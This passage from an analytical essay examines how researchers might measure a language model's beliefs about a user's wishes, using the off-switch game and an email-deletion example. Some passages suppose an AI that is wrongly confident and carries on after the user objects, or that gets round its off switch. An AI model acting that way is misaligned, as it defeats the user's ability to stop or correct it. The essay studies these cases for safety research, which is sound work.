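- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, and doesn't depend on wording.
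- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing its output.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used linear probes for truth to test models against these standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects.

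Uniformity would be especially useful for the off-switch problem. "The user wants these emails deleted" can be true or false, so a general truth probe might read the model's belief about it. But a direction that is consistent across factual subjects may not hold for statements about people's wishes. Testing this would require cases where the researchers know what each user wanted.

A probe trained directly on users' wishes could easily learn something other than those wishes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a published probe that classified simple statements as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probe had trained on some other negated statements. Many properties coincide with truth in a limited dataset, and the probe had apparently learned one of those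 instead of truth.

The obvious substitute for "this user wants this" is "most users would want this". The two coincide in nearly all ordinary data but differ when someone has an unusual preference, which is when their objection matters most. Keeling and Street raise a related possibility, that a probe could predict truth by detecting something like a desire that happens to correlate with it. This is a particular risk here because developers train models to do what users want. A model's inclination to act will therefore usually match the user's wish for the action, and a probe could be detecting the inclination instead of the wish.

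### A belief fitted to many choices

Inferring the belief from a range of choices fits the theory best, because the off-switch game defines the robot's posterior by its role in choosing the best action, not by where the robot stores it. Fitting beliefs and thresholds separately also addresses the ambiguity about the deleted emails, since a careless threshold should show up across many cases.

Smolin and Wilder found that such a belief can predict choices in new kinds of situations. They fitted one decision rule to two ways of presenting the stakes, such as thresholds and error costs, and used it to predict decisions in a third, such as bets. They also tested it on a subject left out of the fitting. The predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly for the most capable models but were much less accurate for weaker ones. This is good evidence that the belief does more than summarise the answers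 used to fit it.

Any behaviour can be explained by assuming strange enough beliefs and preferences. Wilder therefore argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that attributing beliefs requires a standard of what a reasonable agent would believe and do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* gives a formal example in which preferences may depend on every detail of a case. The model could then prefer whatever it did in each case, and its beliefs would explain nothing. Smolin and Wilder avoid this by allowing only simple relationships between belief and choice, but their scale still comes from stated probabilities and inherits any bias in them.

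The method is also slow, since it takes many answers to establish one belief, so it is better suited to testing a model before release than to deciding whether to delete a particular batch of emails. Even in testing, it may measure the model's usual belief rather than the one behind a given action, since predictions were generally better when the reports and decisions followed the same piece of reasoning.

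Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that researchers could identify stable beliefs from behaviour alone, partly because language models did little besides produce text. This objection is weaker now that models work as agents and choose among many actions.

### Varying the stakes

An experimenter could separate a high belief from a low threshold by repeating the email case in fresh sessions and changing only the harm of an unwanted deletion. For example, the experimenter could vary how easily the user can restore the emails from a backup, since this gives little evidence about whether the user wants them deleted.

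If an unwanted deletion does H points of harm and the other figures stay the same, acting alone is best when

p / (1 − p) > 0.9 × H

A model with a belief of 0.90 should delete the emails when the harm is below 10 and ask when it is above. With a belief of 0.99, it should switch at 110. Suppose the model in the example switches at 110. This suggests a belief of 0.99, but a model that is 90% sure and treats every harm as one eleventh of its real size would switch at the same point. Let w be the weight the model gives to harm, with 1 being correct, and H* the harm at which it switches. Then

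p / (1 − p) = 0.9 × w × H*

One equation can't determine both p and w, so varying the stakes in a single case isn't enough. The experimenter also needs a case in which the model knows the probability. For example, the prompt could say that the emails belong to one of 100 users, chosen at random, 90 of whom want them deleted. If the model switches at a harm of 10 in this case, it weighs harm correctly, and its belief in the original case was 0.99. If it switches at 110, as it did in the original case, it gives harm one eleventh of the correct weight, and its original belief was 0.90.

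This assumes that the model accepts the stated 90%, weighs harm equally in both cases, and correctly judges the user's error rate and the downside of asking. Varying the error rate and the downside of asking one at a time would check whether the model judges them correctly. The method also needs a model that responds to stakes. The small models in Moon's study hardly did, even when the prompt gave them the probability, so they might have no clear switching point.

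The model's stated probability should not change with the harm, because whether a backup exists has little to do with what the user wants. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* reports a milder version of this test, in which the prompt said that the stated probability would be scored by squared error. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the question did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's answers much more.

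Researchers could also ask the model what influenced its decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two profiles with graded attributes, then compared the attribute each model said mattered most with the one its choices suggested mattered most. In the email case, the attributes could be the user's likely wishes and the harm of a mistake.

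Another test is to have the user object without being asked. After the objection, a model that started with a belief of 0.99 would still favor deleting the emails, as in the worked example, but one that started at 0.90 should drop to 0.50 and stop. This test also shows whether the person's decision can change the belief, which Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards don't cover because they leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time.

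### Deference with no posterior behind it

A model may ask for permission simply because its training rewarded checking with the user before deleting anything. Such a model will ask about the emails, just as a model with a belief of 0.90 and the correct threshold would. The two will behave differently when the situation changes.

| Situation | Belief of 0.90, updated on evidence | Habit of asking before deleting |
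|---|---|---|
| Original case | asks | asks |
| A backup cuts the harm from 30 to 1 | deletes | asks |
| A message from the user raises the belief to 0.99 | deletes | asks |
| Equally harmful action that isn't a deletion | asks | goes ahead |

A posterior also predicts how much the behaviour should change. Suppose a message is 11 times as likely from a user who wants the emails gone as from one who doesn't. It would raise the belief that the user wants them gone from 0.90 to 0.99, and the harm at which the model starts asking should then rise from 10 to 110. If the model is following a trained habit instead, the same message might change that threshold by a different amount.

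A model trained on enough varied examples could learn a set of habits that matches the posterior in every familiar case. The best tests therefore combine stakes and evidence in ways the training didn't cover. If the model still makes the right choices, it matters less in practice whether it has a posterior or a very good set of habits.

Friedman and Duede discuss a similar difference between belief and acceptance in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026). Accepting something means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent. Belief responds to evidence and stays fairly stable across contexts, while acceptance can change with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart.

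Changing the stakes would help identify the posterior if researchers measure each signal as well as the model's action. The action should change with the potential harm even if the model's belief stays the same, because the threshold for acting changes. If the probe reading or stated confidence falls when the backup is removed, that signal is behaving more like acceptance than belief.

Trained caution can be safer than a posterior when the posterior is wrong. A model that is mistakenly 99% sure it is right would carry on after the user objects, whereas one trained to stop whenever a user objects would stop. But trained caution may not cover a new way of getting round the off switch.

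A robot could also accept being switched off without being uncertain about its goals. *The Off-Switch Game* discusses an earlier proposal by Soares and colleagues to change a robot's utility function so that the robot allows shutdown but otherwise behaves as before. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot doesn't resist, but unlike a robot that is uncertain about what the person wants, it has no reason to ask for the person's opinion or protect the switch.

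### If no candidate qualifies

Philosophers disagree about what it would mean if none of these signals met the requirements. Keeling and Street argue that when researchers attribute confidence to a model, they generally mean that it has a real mental state. They reject the idea that such claims are shorthand for next-token probabilities, because researchers also describe models as confident about the world. They also reject the idea that researchers want only useful numbers, because many say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, not just to imitate a well-calibrated person.

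Keeling and Street find it plausible that such states exist, but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, a model's ability to navigate a simulated space might come from degrees of belief about its surroundings or from statistical patterns in text. Probes show that activations contain information about truth, but that information might not be a belief or come in degrees. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results strengthen the case for belief-like states, though not necessarily for precise probabilities.

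On this view, the failure of every candidate could mean that the model has no credences, in which case "it was 90% sure" is false and the off-switch result can't literally explain the model's deference. It could also mean that the model has credences that current methods fail to measure. The explanation could then be correct, but nobody could check it.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat their standards for belief as matters of degree and are open to the possibility that no internal state meets them. In that case, they think describing the model as having beliefs would be unhelpful, or at least much less helpful. The model might still track what people want piecemeal, but it would have no single state to monitor or correct. The two also accept that people can sometimes trust a system without measuring its beliefs if its uncertainty estimates are reliable enough, which supports using a well-calibrated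 outside rule.

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a version of this view. On this view, the disagreement between 0.99 and 0.90 is less puzzling, because neither number has to match a hidden value. If a belief of 0.95 best predicts what the model does across different stakes and evidence, then its belief is about 0.95 and both readings are wrong. If no number predicts its actions well, the model has no definite belief for better instruments to find.

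The off-switch result seems to need only a posterior that the robot acts on, wherever it is stored, because the result describes what the robot will choose given that posterior. But the internal state matters to anyone who wants to monitor the belief during a task or correct it without changing the rest of the model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) treats internal representations and dispositions to act as separate parts of the question of whether a model has a mind. A model could accurately represent what a user wants without being disposed to act on that representation.

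An interpretationist also has to decide whose actions to predict. Wilder asks whether beliefs belong to the underlying model, to the model with a particular system prompt, or to a whole conversation. If a model acts boldly under one prompt and cautiously under another, a belief inferred under the first may not predict when it defers under the second. Developers would then have to test deference separately for each role they give the model.
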